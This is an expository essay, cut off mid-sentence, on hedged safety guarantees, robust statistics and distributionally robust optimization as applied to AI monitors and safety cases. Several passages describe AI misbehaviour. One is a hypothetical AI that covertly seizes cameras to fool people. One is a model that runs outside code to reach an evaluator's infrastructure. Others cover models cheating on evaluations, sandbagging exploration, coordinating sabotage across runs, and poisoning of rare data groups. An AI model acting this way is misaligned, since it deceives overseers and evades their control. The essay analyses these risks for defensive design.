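# Safety guarantees that need weaker assumptions and cost little in the typical case

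## What a safety guarantee assumes, and how to price a weaker assumption

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a conclusion that follows from stated assumptions. For example, a developer might promise that a monitor will miss at most one harmful action in a hundred. A monitor is any program or model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity for signs of harm. The promise holds if the harmful actions that occur in use resemble the ones the developer used to tune the monitor. If they don't, the promise no longer applies, even if the reasoning behind it is correct.

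Other industries write such arguments down in a document called a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the usual definition, a structured and evidenced argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Much of what the argument assumes is about that application and environment.

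The ordinary method works best under a strong assumption, such as that the training data are perfectly clean. A hedged method keeps its guarantee under a weaker assumption, such as that no more than 5% of the data are bad. In the typical case, where the strong assumption is true, the hedged method usually performs somewhat worse than the ordinary one and its extra protection isn't needed.

A guarantee is valid if its promise is kept, and its efficiency is how good the result is when all goes well. A monitor that raises the alarm at every action never misses a harmful one, so its guarantee is valid under any assumption, but the monitor is useless because it also flags every safe action. The interesting methods give up a little efficiency to stay valid in more situations.

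### Premium and protection

The vocabulary for this trade-off comes from statistics. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) studied the long-standing practice of discarding readings that lie far from the rest. Anscombe thought the practice was more like a householder's fire insurance than a kind of significance test, as earlier writers had treated it. The householder can ask what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how great the danger of fire is. A householder who accepts that fires happen doesn't worry much about the last question, provided the premium is moderate and the protection is good.

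Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, put the two main quantities into formulas:

premium = (variance with the rule − variance without it) ÷ variance without it, when every reading is good

protection = (mean squared error without the rule − mean squared error with it) ÷ mean squared error without it, when one reading is bad

Suppose a chemist averages four readings from an instrument of known precision, and drops the most extreme one if it lies more than about 2.8 standard deviations from the average. When all the readings are good, the chemist loses roughly one in 800, and the premium, which is the increase in mean squared error, is 2% by Anscombe's calculations. If one reading is wrong by ten standard deviations, Anscombe's formula gives the plain average 26 times its normal mean squared error. Dropping that reading lowers the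 error to 1.33 times normal, so the protection, which is the reduction in error, is about 95%.

A rule with the same 2% premium can also give almost no protection. With three readings and an instrument of unknown precision, the rule lets the chemist drop an extreme reading only if it lies more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme does. It reliably catches an error only when the error reaches hundreds of standard deviations. Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd". A low premium is not evidence of protection, so anyone choosing a hedge has to check both.

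Beyond outliers, the general problem looks like this. Let *d* be a design, *P₀* the typical case, *U* a wider set of cases that includes it, and *L(d, P)* the expected loss of the design in case *P*. The designer wants to

minimize *L(d, P₀)* subject to *L(d, P)* ≤ *c* for every *P* in *U*.

The designer chooses the size of *U* and the height of the cap *c*. When the members of *U* are probability distributions, the set is called an ambiguity set. Anscombe started from the other side of the trade-off. He fixed the premium, meaning the performance given up in the typical case, and asked how much protection it provided. Huber's estimator is a later solution of a similar kind, which limits the influence of extreme readings without discarding them.

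### When a hedge pays

Take a hedge that costs 2 points of performance when the strong assumption holds and saves 60 points when it fails. If the assumption fails with probability *p*, the hedge saves 60*p* on average and costs 2(1 − *p*). It pays once 60*p* exceeds 2(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 2/62, or about 3.2%. In general the break-even chance is the premium divided by the sum of premium and protection, with both in the same units. (Guttman and Smith's two fractions have different denominators and need converting first. In units of the normal variance, the chemist pays 0.02 to save about 24.7, so the rule pays if more than about one sample in 1,200 contains such an error.)

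When the break-even chance of failure is low, people who disagree about the danger can still agree to hedge. Someone who puts the chance of failure at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% should both accept losing 2 points if the assumption holds in order to save 60 if it fails. If the hedge loses 20 points instead of 2, the break-even chance rises to 25%, and only the second person should take it.

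The calculation treats one loss of 60 points as equal to thirty losses of 2 points. That is reasonable for a spam filter but much less so for an irreversible failure, so the general problem has a hard cap as well as an average.

### Why the chance of failure is hard to know

Insurers have long records of fires, but AI developers have few comparable cases from which to estimate how often an assumption fails. Anscombe remarked that a study of how often bad readings occur is hardly possible without plenty of readings. With no other evidence, it takes about 92 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an assumption fails less than 3.2% of the time. For an assumption like "this model is not working against its overseers", a trial is a whole model with its own training history, so a million queries to one model count as one trial.

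So developers argue for a numerical estimate of risk or, more often, a verbal rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates misalignment risk in high-stakes settings "low", but acknowledges that the evidence could still support "very low". Because these ratings are not numerical, they can't be compared with the 3.2% figure.

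The 2026 estimate of how often the assumptions fail itself depends on an assumption. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, the estimate splits the risk by type of misalignment and treats each part as roughly the product of the likelihood of the misalignment, the harm it would do and the likelihood that the harm gets past the safeguards. Many of the arguments that these factors are small take the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence. That inference is sound only if the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving traces. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than believed, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize evaluations more often than believed.

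Outside review is limited by what the reviewers can access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Counts of observed failures can also be too low. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to count attempts by models to cheat on its evaluations, it treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. Past frequencies also don't cover kinds of failure that haven't been seen before. In one AISI case, staff had misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

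The premium and the protection are easier to measure. A developer can estimate the premium by running the ordinary and hedged methods side by side on clean data, and the protection by deliberately corrupting the data and running both again. However, this shows protection only against the kind of failure the developer thought to stage.

### The usual assumptions

Most claims about the safety of an AI system lean on some of the following.

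- The labels are clean. People supply many of the answers and ratings from which a model learns, and the ordinary method takes them as correct, or as wrong only at random.
- There is no distribution shift, that is, no difference between the cases on which the system was trained or tested and those it meets in use.
- The reward model is accurate. A reward model is a learned score that stands in for human judgement of an AI system's output. Training pushes the system towards high scores, including high scores that a person would not have given.
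- Safeguards fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, and as much as 10% if they share the same blind spots.
- The model is cooperative: it does not behave well under test in order to behave differently later, and does not look for the gaps in its oversight.

The last assumption differs in kind from the others because an uncooperative model might deliberately look for the weakest point, and could then break several of the other assumptions at once. Bad labels and unfamiliar inputs can also do great damage, but not deliberately.

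### A safety case that writes its assumptions out

Debate is a proposed training method for questions whose answers people cannot easily judge. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge (or a model imitating one) decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use such training to argue that an AI research agent inside an AI company is safe. In this scenario, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

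The argument has four steps. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently. In any such equilibrium the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly larger ε. Finally, errors at rate ε cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues name the conditions for each step. The first step needs "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters have not been avoiding winning moves to keep training from reinforcing them. Nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. The second step needs a form of debate in which a player cannot win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can find with feasible computation. It also needs human judgement that is good enough on the questions that reach the judges. Random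 mistakes should average out over training, but a consistent bias will not.

The second step also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities that enter the debate must not flip its conclusion. In the version of debate that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, an unstable question gets no answer, so a failure of stability makes the system less useful but not less truthful.

Buhl and colleagues replace a strong assumption about distribution shift with a weaker one. An ordinary argument would require use to resemble training. They instead keep training the system on its live work, which leaves a window of *k* decisions before each update. If a single decision can do at most ρ of damage, the exposure is about ρ*k*, and the argument needs only that ρ*k* be small relative to the total value at stake. This requires a debate over every answer and action, and an agent shut off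 from the outside world. For work in which one bad decision is a disaster, the weaker assumption is also false and the argument fails.

In the fourth step, Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a hostile and competent system had chosen it, because nobody can tell where the judging goes wrong. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions and the agent averages one per run. A single run is then very unlikely to succeed, but twenty runs that could coordinate would have enough bad actions between them, so the argument also depends on the resets preventing coordination.

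Buhl and colleagues do not think the whole argument is strong with current techniques, and they leave the evidence for stability blank, but a critic can at least see which assumption to challenge.

### For and against assuming the worst

Treating every error as hostile is a form of worst-case thinking, which has a long history in AI safety. The basic argument for it is that good average performance on the training distribution is weak evidence against rare failures, and a single failure of a powerful system might be disastrous. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because the world is more varied than any test procedure, and some failures will appear only after deployment.

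In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes how he plans for the worst case. He looks for training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and inventing a story in which it fails. In one such story, an AI picks plans by how good the predicted camera footage looks to people, and it finds a plan that covertly takes control of the cameras and shows people something pleasant. Christiano does not know whether or when that would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the story is consistent with everything he knows.

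This sets a much higher bar, yet Christiano thinks it can make the research easier. Inventing one failure story is quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, toy examples count, and the result does not depend on forecasts of what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this test at 25–50%. Many people told him the task was impossible because any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions. He replied mostly with intuitions, and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. He also wanted to measure the overhead, and wrote that it matters a great deal whether the safe version of a computation takes 1.01 or 101 times the resources.

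People assume the worst for independent reasons. One is that they face an opponent. If an AI system is searching for a harmful plan that its ten human reviewers will overlook, we can't rely on such plans being rare. Another is that they want a guarantee that applies generally. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, which is usually false, because a scheme that stays secure under that assumption also works in every milder situation. Calling the assumption far-fetched is a fair objection to the first reason if no opponent exists, but it is irrelevant to the second.

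Neither reason applies to a process that could produce a dangerous model but isn't designed to. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, is such a process. If half the models it could reach were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half, and a worst-case assumption would ignore that.

There are two serious objections to worst-case design. Without any limit on what can go wrong, no method of learning from past data can guarantee anything about future cases, so either all methods tie or the design that does nothing ranks best. Even with limits, if they are very wide, the best worst-case design may still be unacceptably bad in ordinary use. For example, it may be impossible to make a language model robust to every possible input without severely degrading its normal performance.

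Both objections are strong against an unrestricted worst case but weaker against the constrained problem above. A designer can assume the worst about one thing, such as which 5% of the labels are wrong, and keep ordinary statistical assumptions about the rest. Since asking for a good result in all circumstances would be hopeless, the designer can also ask for low regret, meaning a result not much worse than the best available in the same circumstances. The guarantee then depends on the remaining assumptions, and if they are unrealistic, the method will be brittle no matter how pessimistic the designer was about the one thing.

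ARC, Christiano's former organization, now relies more on probability. It plans to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The worst-case requirement now applies to the estimator, which must hold up against adversaries. If the plan works, it would supply the number missing from the break-even calculation, at a cost ARC hopes will be manageable.

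## Robust statistics: estimates that survive some bad data

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. The errors might come from a careless annotator, a broken script or someone trying to corrupt the result. For simple estimates, statisticians can use a formula to calculate how much accuracy a robust method loses when the data has no errors.

### The contamination model

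Peter Huber proposed the standard model of bad data in 1964. In this model, which Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, sets out, readings come from the mixture

(1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*,

where *P* is the distribution of good readings, *Q* is any distribution at all, and ε is the share of bad readings. The strong assumption is that ε is zero. The weak assumption is that ε stays below some limit, and that *P* is still well behaved, for example a normal distribution centred on the true value.

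In Huber's model, an adversary can add bad readings but can't see the good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a harsher model in which the adversary inspects the whole sample and replaces up to a share ε of it with whatever they like. This is closer to deliberate data poisoning, since someone who can edit a dataset can usually delete from it too.

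Three quantities describe how an estimate behaves under contamination.

- The influence function gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a point *x*, per unit of contamination. If *T*(*F*) is the estimate for a distribution *F*, and Δₓ puts all its weight on *x*, it is the limit of [*T*((1 − *t*)*F* + *t*Δₓ) − *T*(*F*)] ÷ *t* as *t* goes to zero.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad readings that can push the estimate arbitrarily far away. For any estimate that shifts along with the data it is at most 50%, because once half the readings are bad, nothing in the data shows which half to believe.
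- Efficiency is the variance of the best estimate divided by the variance of the one in use, when every reading is good and normal. The premium is therefore 1 ÷ efficiency − 1.

### From the mean to a redescending estimator

For readings with a standard deviation of 1, the influence function of the mean is *x*, the distance of the bad reading from the centre, so the influence grows without limit. The mean has 100% efficiency under normal data, but its breakdown point is zero because one sufficiently extreme reading can move it anywhere.

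The median, the middle value, has a bounded influence function. A bad reading far above the centre pulls it up exactly as much as one slightly above, and its breakdown point is 50%. But the median is much less precise than the mean when the data are normal. Its variance is then π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, according to the variance formula in Loh's notes. Its efficiency is about 64%, so the median of 100 good readings is roughly as precise as the mean of 64. It loses precision because it uses only which side of the centre each reading falls on and ignores how far away the reading is.

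Huber's estimator treats nearby readings as the mean does and distant ones as the median does. It is the value *T* that solves

Σ ψ(*xᵢ* − *T*) = 0,

where ψ(*r*) = *r* if *r* lies between −*k* and *k*, and otherwise ψ(*r*) is −*k* or *k*. Estimators of this form are called M-estimators, and different choices of ψ give different members of the family: ψ(*r*) = *r* is the mean, and the sign of *r* gives the median. Under normal data the variance, relative to the mean's, is the average of ψ² divided by the square of the average slope of ψ. With *k* = 1.345 that is 0.710 ÷ 0.821², or 1.053. The efficiency is about 95% and the premium about 5%.

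The protection is large by comparison. Suppose 5% of readings carry errors with a standard deviation of 10, equally likely to be high or low. The mean then has 5.95 times its normal variance. A bound in Loh's notes limits the variance of Huber's estimator to 1.26 times that normal level, however large the symmetric errors become. At these figures, Huber's estimator has lower expected variance than the mean if the chance of such contamination is above about 1.1%.

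In Huber's estimator, a wildly wrong reading still has as much influence as a moderately wrong one. In a redescending estimator, the influence falls back to zero as readings get farther from the centre. The best-known example is Tukey's biweight, with ψ(*r*) = *r*(1 − (*r*/*c*)²)² when |*r*| is below *c*, and zero beyond it. With *c* = 4.685, its efficiency is also about 95%, and a reading's influence peaks at about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre and falls to zero at 4.685. However, the equation can have several solutions, and a cluster of bad readings may form one of its own, so the calculation has to start near the right answer.

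### Ten ratings, one of them wrong

Ten reviewers rate the safety of a model's answer from 0 to 100:

70, 72, 74, 75, 76, 78, 78, 79, 80, 84.

Earlier work showed that reviewers typically differ with a standard deviation of 4 points. A script then fails to parse one of the 78s and records it as a 0.

| Estimate | Clean ratings | With one 0 | Change | Efficiency under normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
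| Mean | 76.6 | 68.8 | −7.8 | 100% |
| Median | 77.0 | 75.5 | −1.5 | 64% |
| Huber, *k* = 1.345 | 76.5 | 75.5 | −1.0 | 95% |
| Biweight, *c* = 4.685 | 76.6 | 76.4 | −0.2 | 95% |

For Huber's estimate, *k* corresponds to 1.345 × 4, or about 5.4 points. In the corrupted data, the ratings 0 and 70 each count as 5.4 points below the estimate, and the 84 counts as 5.4 above. The other seven ratings, which add up to 534, count in full. The equation becomes 534 − 7*T* − 5.4 = 0, so *T* is about 75.5. If the script had recorded −1,000 instead of 0, the mean would have fallen to −31.2, and the other three estimates would not have changed.

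Deleting the outliers and averaging what is left works badly. SMAC Group's *Robust Regression Methods* gives several reasons, including that outliers are hard to recognize without a robust estimate to measure them from, and that one outlier can mask another. In the example of the ten ratings, someone who doesn't know the usual spread and calculates it from the corrupted data gets a standard deviation of 24.5, because the zero inflates it. The zero is then only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the common rule of deleting anything more than three away doesn't remove it. With ten readings, no single value can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so the rule can never delete anything.

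A high breakdown point can also be falsely reassuring. No estimate can go to infinity on a scale from 0 to 100, but a much smaller shift may change a decision. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) therefore ask what share of the data somebody would have to change to move an estimate by a set amount. Suppose the developer releases the model only if the median rating is at least 75. Replacing the two highest ratings, 20% of the data, with zeros lowers the median from 77 to 74.5 and blocks the release, even though the median's breakdown point is 50%.

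### High breakdown and high efficiency together

Regression predicts one quantity from others, and those inputs can also contain bad data. A point with an extreme input can have a large effect on the fit, and Huber's estimator does not protect against this. For a while, it seemed that a regression method could have a high breakdown point or high efficiency, but not both.

*High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression* (Yohai, 1987) describes MM-estimates, which have a breakdown point of 50% and are highly efficient under normal errors. They are calculated in three stages. The first stage fits the data with a method that has a high breakdown point but may be inefficient. The second uses the errors of that fit to make a robust estimate of how widely good points scatter. The third holds that scatter fixed and solves for an M-estimate with a redescending ψ, such as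 the biweight. The first fit solves the problem of multiple solutions by providing a safe starting point, and the third stage recovers the efficiency.

SMAC Group fits an MM-estimate to 47 stars in a cluster in the direction of Cygnus, predicting brightness from surface temperature. Among most of these stars, the hotter ones are brighter, but ordinary least squares gives a negative slope, −0.41, because of four cool, very bright stars. The MM-estimate gives those four a weight of zero and has a slope of +2.25.

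### The error that remains

More data reduces random error but does not remove the effect of contamination. Suppose the true value is either 0 or 0.13 standard deviations, and 5% of the readings are bad. An adversary can add slightly high readings in the lower case and slightly low readings in the higher one, so that the readings have the same distribution in both cases. No method can then tell the two cases apart, even with infinitely many readings, so any estimate will be off by at least about 0.066 standard deviations in one of them.

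For small ε, this unavoidable error is proportional to ε. Loh shows that the median is optimal here, since no estimate that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias. With 5% contamination, the median's random error shrinks to the size of that worst-case bias at about 360 readings. Beyond that point, removing bad data helps more than collecting new data.

The minimum error depends on what we assume about the good readings. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if we know only that their variance is bounded, the unavoidable error is of order √ε. An adversary can then hide bad readings among rare but legitimate extreme ones. Leaving constants aside, 5% contamination gives a minimum error of about 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.05.

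### Heavy tails

Some data are hard to average even when every reading is correct. Losses from security incidents are a plausible example, because most are small and a few are enormous. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Here the strong assumption is that extreme readings are as rare as under a normal distribution, and the weak assumption is that the variance is finite.

The median-of-means estimator randomly splits the readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose there are 11,100 readings with standard deviation σ, in 111 groups of 100. Each group average has a standard error of σ/10, so Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that it is within two standard errors, or 0.2σ, of the true mean at least 75% of the time. The median can be off by more than 0.2σ only if at least half of the group averages are, and the probability of that is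 below one in a million. For the plain mean of all the readings, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the error is below 9.5σ at the same confidence.

This gap reflects a limit of the plain mean, not just a weakness of the inequality. Oliveira (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, explains that the plain mean cannot have normal-style guarantees at very high confidence unless the tails are light. The protected estimate is less flexible, though, because the user chooses the number of groups to suit one confidence level. Oliveira proves that no single estimate gives normal-style guarantees over a whole range of levels for every distribution with finite variance.

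Median of means also loses precision when the readings are normal. The group averages are then normal too, and taking the median of many of them brings the efficiency back down to about 64%. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) modifies a version that does not depend on how the readings fall into groups, and obtains nearly the best possible constants under an assumption slightly stronger than finite variance. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys this family of estimators and alternatives such as the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the most extreme readings.

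### Many dimensions

A language model represents a piece of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers, and training involves averaging much longer lists. Until recently, there was no practical way to average lists this long robustly.

In normal data with 10,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical good point is about 100 units from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. An adversary who controls 5% of the points can place them all 100 units away in the same direction. This moves the mean by 5 units, although none of the bad points is unusually far out. Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help much, because an error of 0.066 in each of 10,000 coordinates adds up to a total distance of 6.6.

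Diakonikolas and Kane give this error as order ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The most natural ways of extending the median to many dimensions have an error of this size. Tukey's median reduces it to order ε by combining medians taken along every possible direction. But computing Tukey's median exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the known methods become too slow to use as the number of dimensions grows.

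The breakthrough in 2016 was to look for the combined effect of bad points on the variance, rather than for individual outliers. Bad points can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction, and then they also increase the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along the adversary's direction rises from 1 to more than 470. A filtering algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is close to what good data would produce, the algorithm returns the average. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out along that direction and searches again. Each round may delete some good points, but it provably deletes more bad ones on average. For normally distributed data, the final error is of order ε√log(1/ε), whatever the number of dimensions.

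The original analysis of filtering required far too many samples for real use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proved nearly tight bounds on the amount of data needed and showed that filtering also works when the good data merely have bounded covariance. The user must still know roughly how much good data should vary. Nobody has a formula for this variation in a neural network's internal activity, so the user has to estimate it from a trusted sample.

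### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several language models to score an answer and then average the scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the models' lists of scores. Each list covered at most five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so the √*d* problem barely arises.

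Acharya and colleagues compared the geometric median with the plain average on panels of three judges. Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's, and 0.9% higher in the median comparison. They then replaced 30% of the judges' score lists with random combinations of the highest and lowest possible marks. On one panel, using the geometric median instead of the average reduced the error by about 19%, from about 1.45 to 1.18. When they added unbiased noise instead, the plain average did slightly better.

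The protection is modest partly because the panels are small. If each of three judges fails independently 30% of the time, at least two fail in about 22% of cases, and then the bad scores are the majority. At a 5% failure rate, this happens in less than 1% of cases. But real judges do not err independently. Acharya and colleagues estimated that their three judges were worth only about one and a half independent ones for this purpose.

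The corruption in these comparisons was artificial, but some failures occur naturally. The smallest judge produced unparseable output on a third of the cases in one multilingual benchmark, while the average across judges on another benchmark was 0.6%. Assuming a fixed ε would have been badly wrong for one or the other.

### When nobody knows how much is bad

Some methods, such as the trimmed mean, need ε as an input. Trimming too little leaves bad readings in, and trimming too much discards good ones. The median and geometric median need no such setting. Huber's estimator is an intermediate case, because the best *k* depends on ε, but a poor choice of *k* raises the variance only a little. The value 1.345 is best for contamination of about 5.8%. If symmetric contamination is actually 20%, the worst-case variance is 2.15 with *k* = 1.345 and 2.05 with the best *k*.

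If ε is unknown, however, the developer can't tell how large the error bar should be. The median's worst-case bias is 0.066 standard deviations at 5% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and if the bad readings imitate good ones, the developer can't tell from the data which figure applies. Checking a random sample with a more reliable method can put a limit on ε. If experts review 59 randomly chosen labels and find none of them bad, the developer can be 95% confident that ε is below 5%, provided that the experts recognize a bad label when they see one.

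An adversary who knows the method will choose bad values that don't look extreme. In the ten ratings, replacing a 78 with a 0 moves the biweight estimate by 0.2 points, but replacing it with a 68 moves the estimate by 1 point, as much as it moves the plain mean. Anyone who tests a robust method with only absurd values will therefore overestimate its protection. The theoretical bounds hold even for the worst possible placement of the bad readings.

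A more serious problem is that ε is measured over the whole dataset. Suppose a developer has a million labels, of which 1,000 concern one rare kind of request. An attacker who controls 5% of the data controls 50,000 labels, so they can corrupt all 1,000. The overall estimate would hardly change, but everything the model learned about that kind of request would be wrong. To rule this out, the developer has to assume a limit on contamination within each group that matters, which is a stronger assumption and harder to check in small groups.

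### When the outlier is the warning

Suppose the zero in the ten ratings was deliberate rather than a parsing error. One reviewer noticed that the answer contained working instructions for an attack, and the other nine missed them. The biweight is still 76.4, because it gives the only correct rating no weight. Robust estimates rely on the majority being right, which is reasonable for random mistakes but much less reasonable for flaws that take skill or luck to spot.

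The four stars that the MM-estimate gave no weight were also genuine observations. They are giants, a separate population from the other 43, and the fitted line describes only the ordinary stars well. Similarly, automatic screening set aside the first satellite readings of the Antarctic ozone hole as errors.

The same difficulty affects averages of rare harms. If a system does no damage in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1,000 units of damage in the remaining one, its expected damage is 1 unit per case, but its median damage is zero. Median-of-means with groups of 100 will almost always give zero as well, because about 90% of the groups contain no accident. Its guarantee still holds, since the guarantee is only that the error is below 6.3 units, but a developer who reads the zero as evidence of safety will be badly misled. When a quantity consists almost entirely of rare events, the extreme readings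 carry most of the information, so the groups must be large enough to contain several of them.

Where the typical level does matter, a developer can use the robust estimate and send the readings it discounts to a person. Robust methods are good at finding these readings because outliers do not distort the standard they are measured against. The zero is only 2.8 inflated standard deviations below the mean, but 19 ordinary ones below the biweight estimate. If good ratings are normally distributed, the biweight's cut-off would send only about three in a million of them for review. However, a reviewer who saw the flaw and lowered the score to 68 would not trigger the cut-off, so reviewers also need a way to raise a concern whatever score they gave.

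## Distributionally robust optimization: decisions that hold for a range of distributions

Robust statistics deals with errors in data that someone has already collected. But a decision based on perfectly clean data can still turn out badly if later cases come from a different distribution. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, is a way of making decisions that hold up under a range of distributions. The strong assumption is that future cases follow the same distribution as the data. The weak assumption is that they follow some distribution in the ambiguity set *U*. The problem is

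min over *d* of max over *P* in *U* of *L(d, P)*,

where *L(d, P)* is again the expected loss. The designer looks for the design whose worst expected loss is lowest. The typical case has no special place in this formula, so the designer controls the premium mainly through the size of *U*.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) place DRO between two older approaches. DRO is ordinary optimization under a single distribution when *U* contains only that distribution, and it becomes robust optimization when *U* contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and optimizes for the worst single outcome.

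### Ambiguity sets

Scarf's set contained every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues object that such sets always include implausible distributions, which a designer with plenty of data could safely rule out. Many later methods therefore start from the observed data and include every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius.

A divergence set lets an adversary change how often each observed case occurs. Let *w* be the new frequency of a case divided by its old frequency. The chi-squared set of radius ρ contains every reweighting for which the average of (*w* − 1)² over the data is at most ρ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) set limits the average of *w* log *w* instead. Both protect against changes in the mix of observed cases, but the adversary can't add new kinds of case, so a failure that never occurred in the data has a worst-case frequency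 of zero at any radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that when inputs vary continuously, a KL set centred on the data contains the true distribution with probability zero.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the cases in one must move to produce the other. A Wasserstein set therefore includes distributions with new cases, if those cases are close to old ones or rare. It protects against small changes to the inputs, but only if the designer has a measure of distance under which nearby inputs are similarly risky.

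A designer can also divide the data into named groups and let the adversary mix them in any proportions. This protects against any change in how common the groups are, but not if the cases within a group change or if the designer didn't name the group that matters.

Each set contains infinitely many distributions, but the designer doesn't have to search through them. For many sets, the inner maximum has a dual form, an equivalent minimization over one or two numbers. For KL it is

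min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log(average of exp(ℓ/λ)),

where ℓ is the loss in a case. For a Wasserstein set of radius *r* it is

min over λ ≥ 0 of λ*r* + average over observed cases *zᵢ* of max over *z* of [ℓ(*z*) − λ × distance(*z*, *zᵢ*)].

In the Wasserstein formula, λ is a penalty per unit of distance, and the adversary moves each case to wherever the loss minus the penalty for the move is highest. If the loss never rises by more than *K* per unit of distance, then at λ = *K* no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so the worst-case mean is at most the ordinary mean plus *Kr*. For named groups, the maximum is the highest group average, because no mixture of groups can have a higher average than its worst group.

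The Wasserstein bound requires the loss to change gradually, but a pass/fail loss jumps between two values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme example in which every observed case is safe but lies right at the edge of the failure region. Any positive radius then makes the worst-case failure rate 100%.

### The variance formula

For the chi-squared set, we can solve the adversary's problem by hand. Let μ and *V* be the mean and variance of the loss in the data. Because *w* averages to 1, the reweighting raises the mean loss by

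average of (*w* − 1)(ℓ − μ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (*w* − 1)², times the square root of *V*. The increase is therefore at most √(ρ*V*). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing

*w* = 1 + √(ρ/*V*) × (ℓ − μ),

which is allowed as long as no frequency becomes negative. That is the case for bounded losses and small ρ, so

worst-case mean = μ + √(ρ*V*).

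Suppose a monitor fails in 10% of test cases, so *V* = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and let ρ = 0.01. The worst-case failure rate is 0.10 + √(0.01 × 0.09) = 0.13. Under the worst-case distribution, each failure is 1.3 times as common as in the test cases, and each success is about 3% less common.

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound at any radius, and that it holds approximately for other smooth divergences when the radius is small. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the matching worst-case distribution, in which each case gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss is above or below the mean. For a KL set, the formula uses 2ρ instead of ρ because of how KL is scaled. In the example, this gives about 14.2%, compared with the exact KL answer of 14.5%.

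The same radius has a much larger relative effect on rare failures. If the failure rate is one in a million, the failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has a standard deviation of about one in a thousand. With ρ = 0.01, the worst-case rate is then about one in 9,900, roughly a hundred times higher.

For pass/fail losses, however, this hedge changes the estimate but not the decision. The variance depends only on the failure rate, so the design with the lowest failure rate in the data also has the lowest worst-case rate. DRO can choose a different design only if the losses differ in size or the set distinguishes between cases in some other way, such as by group.

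A designer could simply add a penalty for variance and skip the ambiguity set. But that can turn an easy problem into an intractable one, whereas taking a worst case over distributions preserves convexity, the property that makes many optimization problems solvable. (A chi-squared penalty can also keep a trained AI system close to a reference model.)

### What a small hedge gains

Suppose a developer can pay for *x* extra hours of human review a day. In the typical case, the mean loss is 100 + 2*x*², which is lowest with no extra review, and the standard deviation of the loss is 40 − 20*x*. With ρ = 0.01, the worst-case mean is

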